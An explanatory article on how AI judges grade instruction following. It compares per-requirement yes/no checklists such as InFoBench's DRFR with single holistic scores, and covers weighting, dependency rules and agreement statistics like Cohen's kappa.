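# Scoring each requirement separately or giving one overall score: two ways of judging whether an AI followed instructions

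## What are the two ways of judging whether an instruction was followed?

Instruction following is an AI language model's ability to do what a request asks. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) describes it as following a user's instructions so that the response fits the intended task. A request often includes several requirements, such as a topic, length, tone and layout, and a response can meet some but not others. Comparing two models, or training a better one, therefore requires a way to grade partial success.

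A grader can split the instruction into requirements, check the response against each one, and combine the verdicts with a formula. Each requirement is one thing the instruction asks for, stated so that a response either meets it or does not. Alternatively, the grader can read the whole response and give it a single score, or pick the better of two responses. An AI model that grades the first way is called a decomposed judge, and one that grades the second way is called a holistic judge.

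### Why language models do the grading

People can grade responses, but this is slow and expensive. In *INFOBENCH*, Qin, Song and colleagues (2024) had three experts grade five models' responses to 50 instructions, which took 24 hours of work and cost $1,416. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, graded the same responses in an hour for $19.40. Older automatic metrics, which count words shared with a reference text, cost even less. But Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues (2026) note in *Prosa* that such metrics separate good systems from bad ones but fail to rank the good ones.

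According to *RubriX* (2026), AI judges have become the default for open-ended text, despite being sensitive to the format of the prompt and the order in which it presents things. In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) raise the more basic worry that a grade is only as good as the model that gives it. They also point out that some instructions, such as "Write with a funny tone", have no clear standard for any grader, human or machine.

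An AI judge is usually an ordinary chat model prompted with the response and, normally, the instruction. The prompt may also include a reference answer, a description of each score level, or a list of requirements. The judge returns a score, a preference or a set of verdicts in a fixed format that a program can read, often with a written explanation. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes judges that write the explanation before the verdict, after it, or not at all. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tests judges that write no text and return only a probability for each permitted answer.

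When Qin and colleagues asked GPT-4 for item verdicts, meaning a yes or no on each requirement, they left out the original instruction, assuming the questions already covered it. A judge that sees only the questions cannot catch a requirement they omit.

### One response, judged three ways

One instruction in Qin and colleagues' benchmark is to write ten one-sentence hotel reviews from ten customers, five positive and five negative, followed by a two-sentence summary of the overall sentiment and key points. Each review must begin with "CUSTOMER" and the customer's number. The researchers split this instruction into eight yes/no questions.

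Suppose two models reply. Response A has ten correctly labelled reviews, half of them positive, but one review runs to two sentences and the summary runs to three. Response B has ten flawless reviews and no summary. The item verdicts would be these:

| Requirement | Response A | Response B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contains hotel reviews | yes | yes |
| Exactly ten reviews, from ten customers | yes | yes |
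| Every review is one sentence long | **no** | yes |
| Five reviews positive, five negative | yes | yes |
| Each begins with "CUSTOMER" and a number | yes | yes |
| A summary follows the reviews | yes | **no** |
| The summary has two sentences | **no** | **no** |
| The summary captures the sentiment and key points | yes | **no** |

Response A meets six of the eight requirements and Response B meets five. The rules are strict enough that a single overlong review gets a "no" on the third question. A response that offers nothing to assess also gets a "no", so B fails three items because of one omission.

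Direct scoring means rating one response on a scale without comparing it with another. On Qin and colleagues' scale of 1 to 5, a response gets a 4 if it is mostly accurate but has slight errors or leaves out minor details, and a 3 if it lacks critical details or includes inaccuracies. Response A probably gets a 4. Response B gets a 4 if the judge considers the summary a minor detail and a 3 if the judge considers it critical, and the scale does not specify which it is.

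In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees both responses and chooses the better one. Here it has to weigh the requirements against each other and decide whether two small slips are worse than one missing part. The count in the table avoids this by treating all eight requirements as equal. A user who wanted the reviews for a website and had no use for the summary might well prefer B.

To make these formats comparable, Qin and colleagues converted both direct scores and item verdicts into a win, a tie or a loss for each pair of models on each instruction. A beats B on the item verdicts above, but they tie if each response gets a direct score of 4.

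### The range of designs between the two

Several designs fall between giving one overall score and scoring each requirement separately. They differ in whether the judge has a list of requirements, whether it gives a verdict on each item, and whether the judge or a formula produces the final score.

| Design | What the judge returns | What produces the final score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overall score, no list | One score or preference | The judge |
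| Checklist-guided overall score | One score or preference, sometimes after item verdicts | The judge |
| All item verdicts in one call | A verdict on every requirement | A formula |
| One call per requirement | One verdict per call | A formula |
| Checks by code | Nothing; a program tests the response | A formula |

The oldest judge prompts in wide use don't list separate requirements. In one prompt from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), the judge compares an assistant's answer with a reference answer, identifies and corrects any mistakes, gives an explanation, and ends with a rating from 1 to 10. In a companion prompt, the judge chooses between two assistants. The judge may still get general guidance. For instance, *RubriX* describes Ragas, a scoring tool in which the user describes each score level and the judge picks the one that fits best.

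WildBench is the standard example of a checklist-guided overall score. In *WILDBENCH*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024) took 1,024 difficult tasks from logs of real chatbot conversations. They gave each task a checklist of five to ten questions, drawn from the output of two AI models and reviewed by hand. The judge reads the checklist, the conversation and the response, lists strengths and weaknesses, then gives a score from 1 to 10, where 5 to 6 means a fair response with some issues and 9 to 10 a perfect one. The prompt includes the checklist as a guide, with the instruction "do not limit your assessment to the checklist". No rule links the score to the checklist items, so a response could satisfy every question and still get a 6. WildBench also has a pairwise version, guided by the same checklist, with five possible outcomes from "much better" through a tie to "much worse".

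*Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) moves one step closer to scoring each requirement separately. Its judge answers yes, no or "not applicable" to each checklist item before giving a final score or preference. These answers may well influence the final one, but the final answer doesn't have to match them.

A decomposed judge doesn't have that freedom, because the final score is calculated from its separate verdicts. Malaquias Junior and colleagues use a single call, in which the judge receives the conversation, the response and the whole list of requirements (almost 13 on average before filtering) and returns a yes or no for each. This costs less than a separate call for each requirement, because the judge reads a long conversation once instead of about 13 times. But the answers may affect one another. *Mitigating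 Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) defines an ideal judge as one whose verdict on a requirement doesn't depend on which other requirements accompany it, and calls departures from this ideal "rubric interference".

Asking about each requirement in its own call prevents that kind of interference, because the judge never sees the other items. In a setup that Zhang and colleagues describe as common for open-ended tasks, the judge receives the request, the response and one criterion, writes a short critique, and answers true or false. Longer lists require more calls, but Rao and Callison-Burch found that the cost grows far less than the number of calls. Qin and colleagues used an arrangement between the two, putting their questions to GPT-4 one after another in a single dialogue, so that each answer became context for the next question.

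Separate verdicts can also be graded rather than yes or no. Zhang and colleagues also test a judge that rates how well the response satisfies each criterion from 0 to 10. Splitting up the instruction and using a coarse scale are two different choices, so a study that changes both at once cannot show which one made the difference.

At the far end of the range, IFEval uses no AI judge. Zhou and colleagues built its 541 prompts around 25 types of requirement that a short program can check, such as a minimum number of words, a keyword that must appear a certain number of times, no commas, or output entirely in JSON. Code is the obvious choice for these checks because language models can get them wrong. Qin and colleagues record a case in which GPT-4 confirmed that a 17-character string had exactly 20 characters.

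Checks done by code can also be wrong, though. If the instruction is to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold, the formatting marks can prevent a simple text match, and the program reports a failure. Zhou and colleagues therefore compute a second, "loose" result. The program tests eight versions of the response, covering every combination of keeping or removing the formatting marks, the first line and the last line, and accepts the response if any version passes. The loose check raised the share of requirements that GPT-4 met from 83.57% to 85.37%. But it can also pass responses that should fail, such as one that meets a word limit only after the program deletes its first line.

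Code alone cannot check most real instructions. In the hotel example, a program could count the reviews and check their labels, and could count sentences fairly well, but it could not reliably tell whether five of the reviews are positive. According to *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026), later benchmarks have extended IFEval's approach to more varied and complex combinations of constraints, while some, such as the Chinese benchmark CFBench, rely mainly on an AI judge with a checklist.

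### The same label can mean different designs

Researchers use the words "checklist" and "holistic" inconsistently. Malaquias Junior and colleagues call WildBench's score holistic, although its judge is given a checklist. Rao and Callison-Burch use "holistic" for a judge that reads the whole list at once but returns a separate verdict on each criterion, which is the design that Malaquias Junior and colleagues contrast with holistic scoring. "Checklist" also covers different methods. In Furuhashi and colleagues' experiments, the judge fills in the list and then chooses the final score, whereas in CheckEval, an earlier method that they discuss, the final score is the proportion of "yes" answers.

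Confusion also arises over what gets split up. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) compares "atomic" with "holistic" judges on a different task, deciding whether a reference text supports an answer. The atomic judges break the answer or the reference into claims. None of them breaks an instruction into requirements, and every design, atomic or holistic, returns a single overall verdict.

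A claim such as "checklists help" or "holistic judges do worse" means little unless the reader knows which two designs the researchers compared. A comparison of WildBench's score with separate verdicts isn't direct evidence about a judge with no checklist, and a comparison of one call with many calls involves two judges that both score each requirement separately.

### How researchers measure agreement and accuracy

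The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. Its weakness is that raters who both say yes nearly all the time will agree often even if neither has read the response. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*c is the agreement to expect if each rater guessed at their own usual rate, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*c) / (1 − *p*c)

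A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance, and negative values are worse than chance.

If two raters each say yes to 90% of items, by chance they would both say yes on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of items and both say no on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so chance agreement is 82%. If they actually agree on 86%, kappa is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22. Kappa is low because the raters seldom agree on which items failed. Out of 100 items, both say yes to 83, both say no to 3, and they split on the other 14. Each rater found ten failures, but only three of these were found by both.

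*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case in which two examiners examined the left eyes of 60 dogs to decide whether each was fit for breeding. They agreed on 53 dogs, or 88%, yet kappa was 0.18 because nearly every dog passed. When the researchers altered the data to make passes and failures about equally common but kept the number of agreements at 53, kappa rose to 0.77. *Measuring agreement among several raters* notes that every kappa-like measure can give a low corrected value even when raw agreement is high.

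This matters for instruction following because good models meet most requirements. On Qin and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-4 judged responses from six models and answered "yes" to between 78% and 89% of the questions, depending on the model. Kappas from two studies are hard to compare if the share of "yes" answers differs much between them. The usual labels, such as "fair" for 0.21 to 0.40 and "moderate" for 0.41 to 0.60, do not help with this, and Kowalska and colleagues call the cut-offs somewhat arbitrary.

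Studies in this area also use several measures related to Cohen's kappa. Fleiss' kappa handles more than two raters. Weighted kappa is for ordered scores and penalises a disagreement between 1 and 5 more than one between 4 and 5. Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and it works with any number of raters and with missing ratings. Furuhashi and colleagues use it to compare a judge's 1 to 5 scores with human ones.

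Rank correlation, by contrast, compares two rankings of models. Spearman's coefficient measures how closely the models' ranks match, and Kendall's tau is based on how many pairs of models appear in the same order in both rankings. Both equal 1 when the order is identical, and small changes lower them only slightly. In a ranking of 16 models, four separate swaps between neighbours move half the models but still leave Spearman's coefficient at 0.988. Malaquias Junior and colleagues found this pattern with WildBench-style scoring, where the average correlation between three judges was 0.986, but the two judges whose rankings differed most gave only 7 of 16 models the same rank.

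Accuracy is the share of a judge's verdicts that match a reference verdict. For item verdicts, it has the same weakness as raw agreement. If responses meet 90% of the requirements, a judge that passes every requirement is 90% accurate. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of met requirements that the judge passes and the share of unmet ones that it fails. The judge that passes every requirement gets 100% on the first and 0% on the second, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as a coin flip. In pairwise comparisons, accuracy is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the response that people preferred. Furuhashi and colleagues give half credit when repeated votes end in a tie.

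Rao and Callison-Burch use human labels as the reference verdicts, while Zhang and colleagues use the majority vote of three stronger AI models. "Accuracy" in the second study therefore means agreement with other models, which may make the same mistakes as the judge.

Finally, consistency can be measured without a reference. Zhang and colleagues give a judge the same response and criterion five times and count how often the verdicts match one another, so even a judge that always returns "yes" would get a perfect score.

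## How are separate verdicts turned into one score?

A decomposed judge returns a yes or no for each requirement, but comparing two models takes a single number. That number depends on the formula that combines the verdicts and on how someone divided the instruction into requirements. InFoBench, the source of the hotel-review example, handles both in about the simplest way possible, and many later benchmarks have borrowed from it.

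### Writing the list

InFoBench has 500 instructions and 2,250 yes/no questions. About half of the instructions (the "Easy Set") come from an older collection and average fewer than three questions each. Qin and colleagues created the other half (the "Hard Set") to cover 72 subject areas, and it averages more than six questions per instruction. One expert wrote the questions for each instruction and another checked them. An instruction went into the benchmark only when both agreed that it sounded natural and that every question was clear and covered only one thing.

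The questions cover five kinds of constraint: content (topics or details to include), linguistic (grammar, dialect or vocabulary), style (tone and audience), format (a sonnet, a bulleted list) and number (lengths and counts). Each question can have up to three of these labels. For example, the question of whether a response is a critique of Van Gogh's *Starry Night* concerns both content and format. Grouping the results by label shows that all six models in the main test did best on content and style constraints and worst on number and linguistic ones, which a single overall score per response would not show.

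Expert lists take a lot of work to write. *XIFBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, for most of that work. The model generated constraints for 93 simple instructions, merged one to five of them into each instruction's text, and then split the finished instructions into yes/no questions. This produced 558 instructions with 1,664 questions, which the researchers used to test models in six languages.

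Two people then checked the lists for 60 of the instructions. Nearly all the questions (99.8%) were about something explicitly stated in the instruction, and 95.9% covered a single thing. Only 93.3% of the lists covered every explicit constraint, so about four of the 60 left something out. The XIFBench judge is also given the instruction, but it can't deduct anything for a constraint missing from the list. The two people compared GPT-4o's lists with the instructions, not with lists written by experts, so the check doesn't show how much better experts would have done.

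GPT-4o also sometimes bundled requirements. One of its constraints was to keep "a neutral but informative tone", which Li and colleagues count as two requirements. Whether this becomes one question or two determines how much tone counts towards the score.

### What one fault costs

Qin and colleagues' score is the Decomposed Requirements Following Ratio, or DRFR. Let *r*ᵢⱼ be 1 if the response to instruction *i* meets requirement *j* and 0 if it doesn't, and let *m*ᵢ be the number of requirements in instruction *i*. Then

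DRFR = Σᵢⱼ *r*ᵢⱼ / Σᵢ *m*ᵢ

The score is the number of requirements met divided by the number of requirements in the whole test set. No requirement earns partial credit, so even a minor deviation counts as a "no".

For a single instruction, the ratio is the fraction of its questions that get a "yes". A response to the hotel instruction that is perfect except for one two-sentence review scores 7/8. A response in which all ten reviews are two sentences long also scores 7/8, because it fails the same single question. The earlier Response B, with ten perfect reviews and no summary, scores 5/8 because the missing summary fails three questions.

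Other lists could describe exactly the same instruction and give different results:

| List | One overlong review | No summary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| InFoBench's eight questions | 7/8 = 0.875 | 5/8 = 0.625 |
| The three summary questions merged into one | 5/6 = 0.83 | 5/6 = 0.83 |
| Length checked separately for each of the ten reviews | 16/17 = 0.94 | 14/17 = 0.82 |

Leaving out the summary lowers the score three times as much as writing one overlong review under InFoBench's list, but by the same amount under the merged list.

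Dropping questions that no longer apply can give a response a higher score for skipping a hard requirement. If there is no summary and the judge drops the questions about its length and accuracy, the response scores 5/6, or 0.83. A response with a summary that is too long and misses the point scores only 6/8, or 0.75. Keeping those questions counts the omission three times, which is crude, but it avoids rewarding a model for leaving out the summary.

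### Pooled, per-instruction and all-or-nothing scores

DRFR pools the requirements of all instructions, then divides the number met by the total. Two other common formulas can give very different results from the same verdicts. Suppose a model gets two instructions and meets 3 of 3 requirements on one and 4 of 8 on the other.

| Score | How to compute it | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled ratio | All requirements met ÷ all requirements | 7/11 = 0.64 |
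| Mean per instruction | Average of the fractions for each instruction | (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75 |
| All-or-nothing | Share of instructions with every requirement met | 1/2 = 0.5 |

The scoring method can also change which model ranks higher. A rival model that meets 1 of 3 requirements in one instruction and 7 of 8 in the other has a higher pooled ratio (0.73), but a lower mean per instruction (0.60) and an all-or-nothing score of zero.

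Pooling gives more weight to instructions with long lists of questions. InFoBench's Hard Set has just under half of the instructions but 69% of the questions, so it largely determines the overall score. Claude 2.1, an Anthropic model, scored 82.9% on the Easy Set and 87.9% on the Hard Set, and came third of six overall. A plain average of the two sets would put it fifth, behind Gemini Pro and Llama 2. Neither ranking is wrong, but the pooled one is based on the share of all requirements a model meets, while a user who sends one request at a time may care more about how well it handles the average request. *MoveBench* (2026), a benchmark for sports and health coaching, warns that pooled points and averaged scores generally differ, and recommends that researchers state which they used.

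An all-or-nothing score suits cases where a nearly correct response is useless, such as a form that a program will reject if one field is wrong. It is much harsher than scoring the share of requirements met. On XIFBench, GPT-4o met 93.6% of requirements in English but met every requirement on only 76.9% of instructions. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash met slightly fewer requirements (93.3%) but fully met slightly more instructions (78.1%), so which model ranks higher depends on the formula.

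Such swaps happen because failures can be spread out or bunched together. Under all-or-nothing scoring, ten failures can fail ten responses, or only one if they all occur in the same response. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which Gemini Pro put its answer inside the required tags in only 46.9% of responses. In the others, the checking program also tested the model's reasoning text, and many constraints failed together, which lowered the score per constraint. The all-or-nothing score stayed relatively high because responses with clean tags tended to pass everything. The low score per constraint therefore partly reflected a single formatting failure counted many times, much like the missing hotel summary.

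Bunching probably also explains a result in *ComplexIF* (2026), which tests models on conversations with several turns and several constraints. On the tasks that a program can check, 14 recent models met 37.5% of constraints on average, yet met every constraint on 25.1% of tasks. If failures were scattered at random, far fewer tasks would have every constraint met. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met every constraint on 48.4% of tasks, so even the strictest formula can still distinguish between current models.

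All-or-nothing scoring throws away most of what the judge found. The overlong review, the missing summary and a blank page all score zero. It also makes errors in item verdicts more serious, because one mistaken "no" fails a perfect response.

### Weighting requirements by importance

All three formulas give equal weight to every requirement within an instruction. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple case where this goes wrong. Two responses answer a question about the capital of France. One correctly says Paris. The other names the wrong city, but earns enough extra points for a heading and a friendly closing line to outweigh the error.

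The usual method is a weighted sum. Each requirement gets a weight, the weights add up to 1, and the score is the total weight of the requirements that the response meets. Equal weighting gives each of *K* requirements a weight of 1/*K*, but finding better weights is difficult.

*TOWER* (Ziems, Zhang and Jiang, 2024) used GPT-4 Turbo to arrange InFoBench's questions for each instruction in a tree, with the most basic question at the top and the questions that depend on it below. For example, "Is the text a letter?" would sit above "Is the letter warm and supportive?" A question's weight is 1 divided by its level, so questions on the top level have weight 1, those on the next have 1/2, and so on.

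In the hotel example, one plausible tree has "contains hotel reviews" at the top, the other questions about the reviews and "a summary follows" on the second level, and the two questions about the summary's quality on the third. The weights add up to about 4.17. A response with one overlong review loses 0.5 and scores 0.88, almost the same as before. A response with no summary is still penalized three times, but the second and third deductions are smaller (0.5 + 0.33 + 0.33), and it scores 0.72, up from 0.625.

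To test the weights, Ziems and colleagues asked four students to rank the questions within each instruction by importance, and compared the rankings using Spearman's coefficient:

| Source of the importance order | Average correlation with the students |
| --- | --- |
| The other students | 0.74 |
| Level in the tree | 0.72 |
| GPT-4 Turbo scoring importance from 1 to 5 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4 Turbo ranking the questions | 0.13 |
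| Equal weights | −0.02 |

The last row looks worse for equal weights than it is, because equal weights don't rank the questions and so leave nothing to correlate. People's broad agreement on what matters most in an instruction is a more useful result. Strikingly, GPT-4 Turbo did very badly when asked about importance but very well when asked about dependence. Perhaps the students mostly put the basic task first and the details after it, as a dependency tree does automatically.

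Under the new weights, Llama 3 70B fell from second to fourth of seven models, and GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from fifth to third. Mixtral 8x7B's score rose the most, from 53.4 to 60.2, because it often did the basic task but missed the details. Ziems and colleagues also selected pairs of responses on which DRFR and the tree weights disagreed most. People sided with the tree weights 68% of the time, which gives the weights some support.

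Yang and colleagues ran a more controlled test of weighting, in which every method used the same lists and item verdicts and only the weights differed. Their method asks a model which requirement in each pair matters more, asks again with the order reversed, and ignores any answer that changes. It then looks for the weights that best fit the answers. For example, if a win means twice the weight and one requirement beats two others that tie, the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The model can revise answers that contradict each other. Eight requirements take 56 questions per round, but the weights can then be reused for every response to that instruction.

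One of their six data sets, Precise-IF, consists of pairs of responses to instructions with precise requirements. Equal weights picked the better response 72.0% of the time. Asking GPT-4.1 to assign the weights directly raised this to only 72.3%, while the pairwise method reached 76.2%. The researchers chose two of the method's settings separately for each data set, which may somewhat overstate its accuracy. Weighting can't correct wrong verdicts, and the gain depended on which judge supplied them. It was about three to four points with four of the judges but only 0.8 points with GPT-4.1 mini, the least accurate of the five.

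In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) also kept the lists and verdicts fixed, using health questions and a general set called RubricBench, but found that more elaborate ways of combining the verdicts changed accuracy by only −1.7 to +0.3 percentage points. However, their baseline already weighted the requirements by a model's importance scores from 1 to 5, and they never tested equal weights. One of their alternatives gives less weight to requirements that overlap, and Yang and colleagues found almost no benefit from a version of it on RubricBench either (78.0%, against 77.8% for weights that a model assigned directly). Yang and colleagues' own pairwise method got 79.5%. So the two studies mostly agree where they overlap. The choice of weights can matter, but elaborate formulas don't reliably beat simple ones, and the largest gain for instruction following comes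 from one study that used lists written by a model. Weighting may help less with expert lists, which have fewer trivial or overlapping items.

### When one requirement depends on another

Some requirements only make sense if the response has met another one. An instruction might ask for a description of a painting, in English if the picture contains an animal and in Chinese otherwise. The *Mona Lisa* contains no animal, so its description should be in Chinese. If the model wrote an accurate and elegant description in English, a flat list of requirements would still give it credit for accuracy and elegance.

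Wen, Ke and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition*, built a benchmark, ComplexBench, around such cases. It has 1,150 instructions and 5,306 yes/no questions, and two of its structures create dependencies. In a "Selection", as in the painting example, all the questions about a branch depend on choosing the right branch. In a "Chain", the model does several tasks in order, and all the questions about a later task depend on those about the task before it. If a question gets a "no", every question that depends on it becomes a "no" too, whatever the judge thought of it separately. In symbols, the adjusted verdict on question *q* is

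*r*′ = *r* ∧ (all verdicts that *q* depends on)

where ∧ means "and". The final score is DRFR computed from the adjusted verdicts.

The researchers compared the scores with human choices on 500 pairs of responses, where people could prefer either response or call a tie. The score with dependency rules agreed with people on 61.4% of pairs, the same score without them on 57.4%, and direct scoring from 1 to 10 on 51.2%. Adding the dependency rules therefore increased agreement by a net 20 pairs, a modest improvement.

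TOWER and ComplexBench both improved on plain DRFR, but they fix different faults and treat dependent requirements in nearly opposite ways. TOWER gives these requirements less weight to keep details from outweighing the main task, which also reduces the penalty for a missing summary. ComplexBench fails them automatically when their prerequisite fails, so a response gets no credit for doing the wrong thing well, and a single mistake lowers the score more.

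The ComplexBench rule can also be too harsh. One of its Chain examples asks for the year in which the *Mona Lisa* was painted, then the background, then the painting's impact. Applied literally, the rule would fail a good account of the background and impact if the year was wrong. The same would happen if the judge mistakenly marked a correct year as wrong.

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, found signs of this problem when verdicts were used as training rewards for medical, writing and legal tasks. Models trained with a strict rule like ComplexBench's averaged about 64 points on the final tests, compared with 66 for models trained with a plain weighted sum and 73 to 74 for those trained with a softer rule. Under the softer rule, a requirement keeps 60% of its credit if a weak prerequisite fails and 20% if a strong one does. It loses all its credit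 only if it shouldn't apply at all. The rule also accounts for the judge's uncertainty. If the judge thinks a strong prerequisite is 50% likely to hold, the dependent requirement keeps 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 60%, of its credit.

### Equal weights are a judgment too

Summing or averaging is still the default way to combine verdicts, according to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026). Giving every question equal weight implies that all the questions are equally important, which is a fairly strange claim, even if nobody has to make it explicitly. In the hotel example, the two-sentence limit on the summary matters exactly as much as having five positive and five negative reviews. The person who writes the list also sets the weights without meaning to, since a part of the instruction that gets three questions counts three times as much as a part that gets one.

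*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) suggests exposing such hidden claims by calculating how much of the score a response would keep if it failed one essential requirement and met all the others. Ten hotel reviews that are all positive but meet every other requirement would keep 7/8 of the score. That is far too high if the user wanted the reviews to test a program that separates praise from complaints, because the response would be useless, but it seems about right if the user wanted filler text for a website layout.

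Explicit weights still depend on judgment, but they let people see and dispute it. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which grades financial spreadsheets on 129 criteria, states that its importance levels "were set by judgment". Within a category, one failure at the top level outweighs up to five at a lower level, because the most serious errors make the workbook much less usable.

A holistic judge has to make the same kind of decision, but doesn't write it down. If it gives the response with no summary a 3 or 4, readers can't tell how much the summary counted, and the judge could weigh it differently in the next response without anyone noticing. This freedom can also be an advantage, since the judge can treat a missing summary as one fault instead of three, or adapt to what the user seems to need, without a formula for every case. With separate verdicts, researchers can change the weights afterwards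 and recompute the score without running the judge again. *FinFIRST* (2026), a benchmark for financial search, reports the same verdicts as a pooled ratio, as a score with weights chosen by experts, and as an all-or-nothing score.

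## Do people agree more when they score each requirement separately?

Researchers usually test an AI judge by comparing its ratings with human ratings, which only works if the human ratings are reasonably consistent. People's overall scores often aren't, partly because two people can see the same faults but weigh them differently. People answering a yes/no question about each requirement don't have to weigh the faults against each other, so they should agree more. For instruction following, the main evidence that they do is one experiment with three raters.

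### The InFoBench experiment

The raters were Qin and colleagues' three experts in natural language processing, the field that studies how computers handle text. They rated 250 responses, which came from giving 50 instructions, half from the Easy Set and half from the Hard Set, to five models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude v1 and two small open models, Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 13B. The experts first gave direct scores from 1 to 5, then answered the yes/no questions.

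The researchers then converted both sets of ratings into wins, ties and losses between models. Five models make ten pairs on each instruction, or 500 in all. They used Fleiss' kappa to measure how well the three experts agreed on these results. The conversion has the advantage of ignoring how strict each expert is overall, so an expert who scores three responses 5, 4 and 3 agrees perfectly with one who scores them 4, 3 and 2.

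| Kappa among three experts | Easy Set | Hard Set | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct scoring | 0.241 | 0.302 | 0.284 |
| Item verdicts (DRFR) | 0.537 | 0.493 | 0.532 |
| Difference | 0.296 | 0.191 | 0.248 |

If wins, ties and losses were equally common, a kappa of 0.284 would mean that two experts agree on about 52% of pairs, and 0.532 would mean about 69%. That is a large improvement, but experts using item verdicts would still disagree on nearly a third of pairs.

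Qin and colleagues write in their introduction that judging each requirement separately raised agreement "particularly in Hard Set". In their results, however, the gain was about 50% larger on the Easy Set. This counts against the usual argument for splitting up instructions, which is that it helps most when an instruction has many parts.

### What else could explain the gap

Qin and colleagues had all three experts give overall scores first and item verdicts second, so that the detailed questions wouldn't influence the overall scores. This was a sensible concern, but the experts had then already read and scored every response before they gave any item verdicts, and a second reading may well produce more careful ratings whatever the method. The order could also have lowered agreement on the item verdicts, if the experts' first impressions carried earlier disagreements into them. A better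 design would have each expert start with overall scores on half of the instructions and with item verdicts on the other half.

Separate ratings aren't the only difference between the two methods. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* that the 1 to 5 scale is the same for every instruction, while the yes/no questions are specific to each one. Experts giving a direct score had to work out what the instruction required and how much each fault mattered, but when the same experts answered the questions, they had a list someone else had written. Most of the gain may come from having that list, in which case experts who read it before giving one overall score might agree just as well. Qin and colleagues didn't test that combination.

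A less obvious problem is that ties can raise agreement. Suppose an easy instruction has three questions, Alpaca's response fails one of them, and the other four models' responses meet all three. Every expert records a loss for Alpaca in four pairs and a tie in the other six. The experts agree perfectly, but their verdicts don't show which of the other four responses is best. With direct scores, the experts might give some of those four a 4 and others a 5, and disagree about which deserve the 5. The item verdicts produce more agreement in this case partly because the experts have fewer distinctions to make.

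Kappa's correction for chance doesn't remove this effect, because the experts really do agree on which pairs are ties. Qin and colleagues don't report how many ties each method produced, so it is hard to tell how much this mattered. But full marks were probably common on the Easy Set. In the later test of newer models, GPT-4 passed 90% of the Easy Set's questions. The set averages 2.74 questions per instruction, so about three quarters of GPT-4's responses would get full marks if the failures fell at random. A list with so few questions can't separate good responses very well, which might also explain why the gain was larger on the Easy Set.

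The sample is also small. Qin and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they used only 50 instructions, a tenth of the benchmark. The 500 pairs contain less information than 500 independent pairs would, because each response appears in four of them. The overall gap is wide enough that a repeat of the experiment would probably find one in the same direction. The difference between the Easy and Hard Sets could easily be due to chance, since only 25 instructions came from each.

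### Where the experts still disagreed

Splitting an instruction into questions doesn't make every question clear. Qin and colleagues found that, on about 30% to 40% of the questions, the experts split two to one on at least two of the five responses. Some questions depend on vague words in the instruction, such as "around" in a letter of "around 250 words" or "appealing" in a request for an appealing title. One Easy Set instruction is to write a questionnaire that helps hotel guests write reviews, and one of the questions for it is whether the questionnaire is helpful. Two people who would disagree about that when giving an overall score will also disagree when they answer the question separately.

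The researchers also gave the yes/no questions to paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The majority vote of three workers matched the experts' majority on 84% of item verdicts. But when the researchers converted these verdicts into wins, ties and losses, the workers matched the experts on only 51.6% of pairs and picked the opposite winner in 13.7%.

The number of verdicts in each comparison helps explain the drop. Comparing two responses to a Hard Set instruction takes about twelve verdicts, six for each response. The workers matched the experts on 81% of Hard Set verdicts, and at that rate the chance of matching on all twelve would be only about 8% if the errors were independent. Many errors cancel out or leave the winner unchanged, but far from all do. So people can agree with experts on most single verdicts and still often disagree with them about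 which response is better, which means a list of requirements isn't enough to let just anyone replace an expert.

### Teachers, markers and conference audiences

Educators have long asked whether to give a work one overall mark ("holistic" marking) or to judge its parts separately ("analytic" marking). *Analytic or Holistic* (Jönsson and Balan, 2018) describes an experiment in which 24 Swedish teachers graded four 12-year-olds learning English, using the same four pieces of writing from each child. The researchers randomly assigned 13 teachers to grade each piece as it arrived during the semester and then choose a final grade. The other 11 received all the pieces at once and gave only the final grade.

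The teachers who graded each piece agreed on 66% of final grades, compared with 46% for the others, and kappa was 0.60 compared with 0.41. Within each group, the teachers ranked the children in almost the same order, with average rank correlations of 0.97 and 0.94. They disagreed mostly about which grade a given level of work deserved, and much less about which children did better.

This result supports splitting up a judgment, but it supports DRFR only loosely. The teachers split the work by assignment, not by requirement, and they didn't use a formula to calculate the final grade. Those who graded each piece also had the same advantage as the InFoBench experts, because they had spent a whole semester with the children's writing before choosing a final grade.

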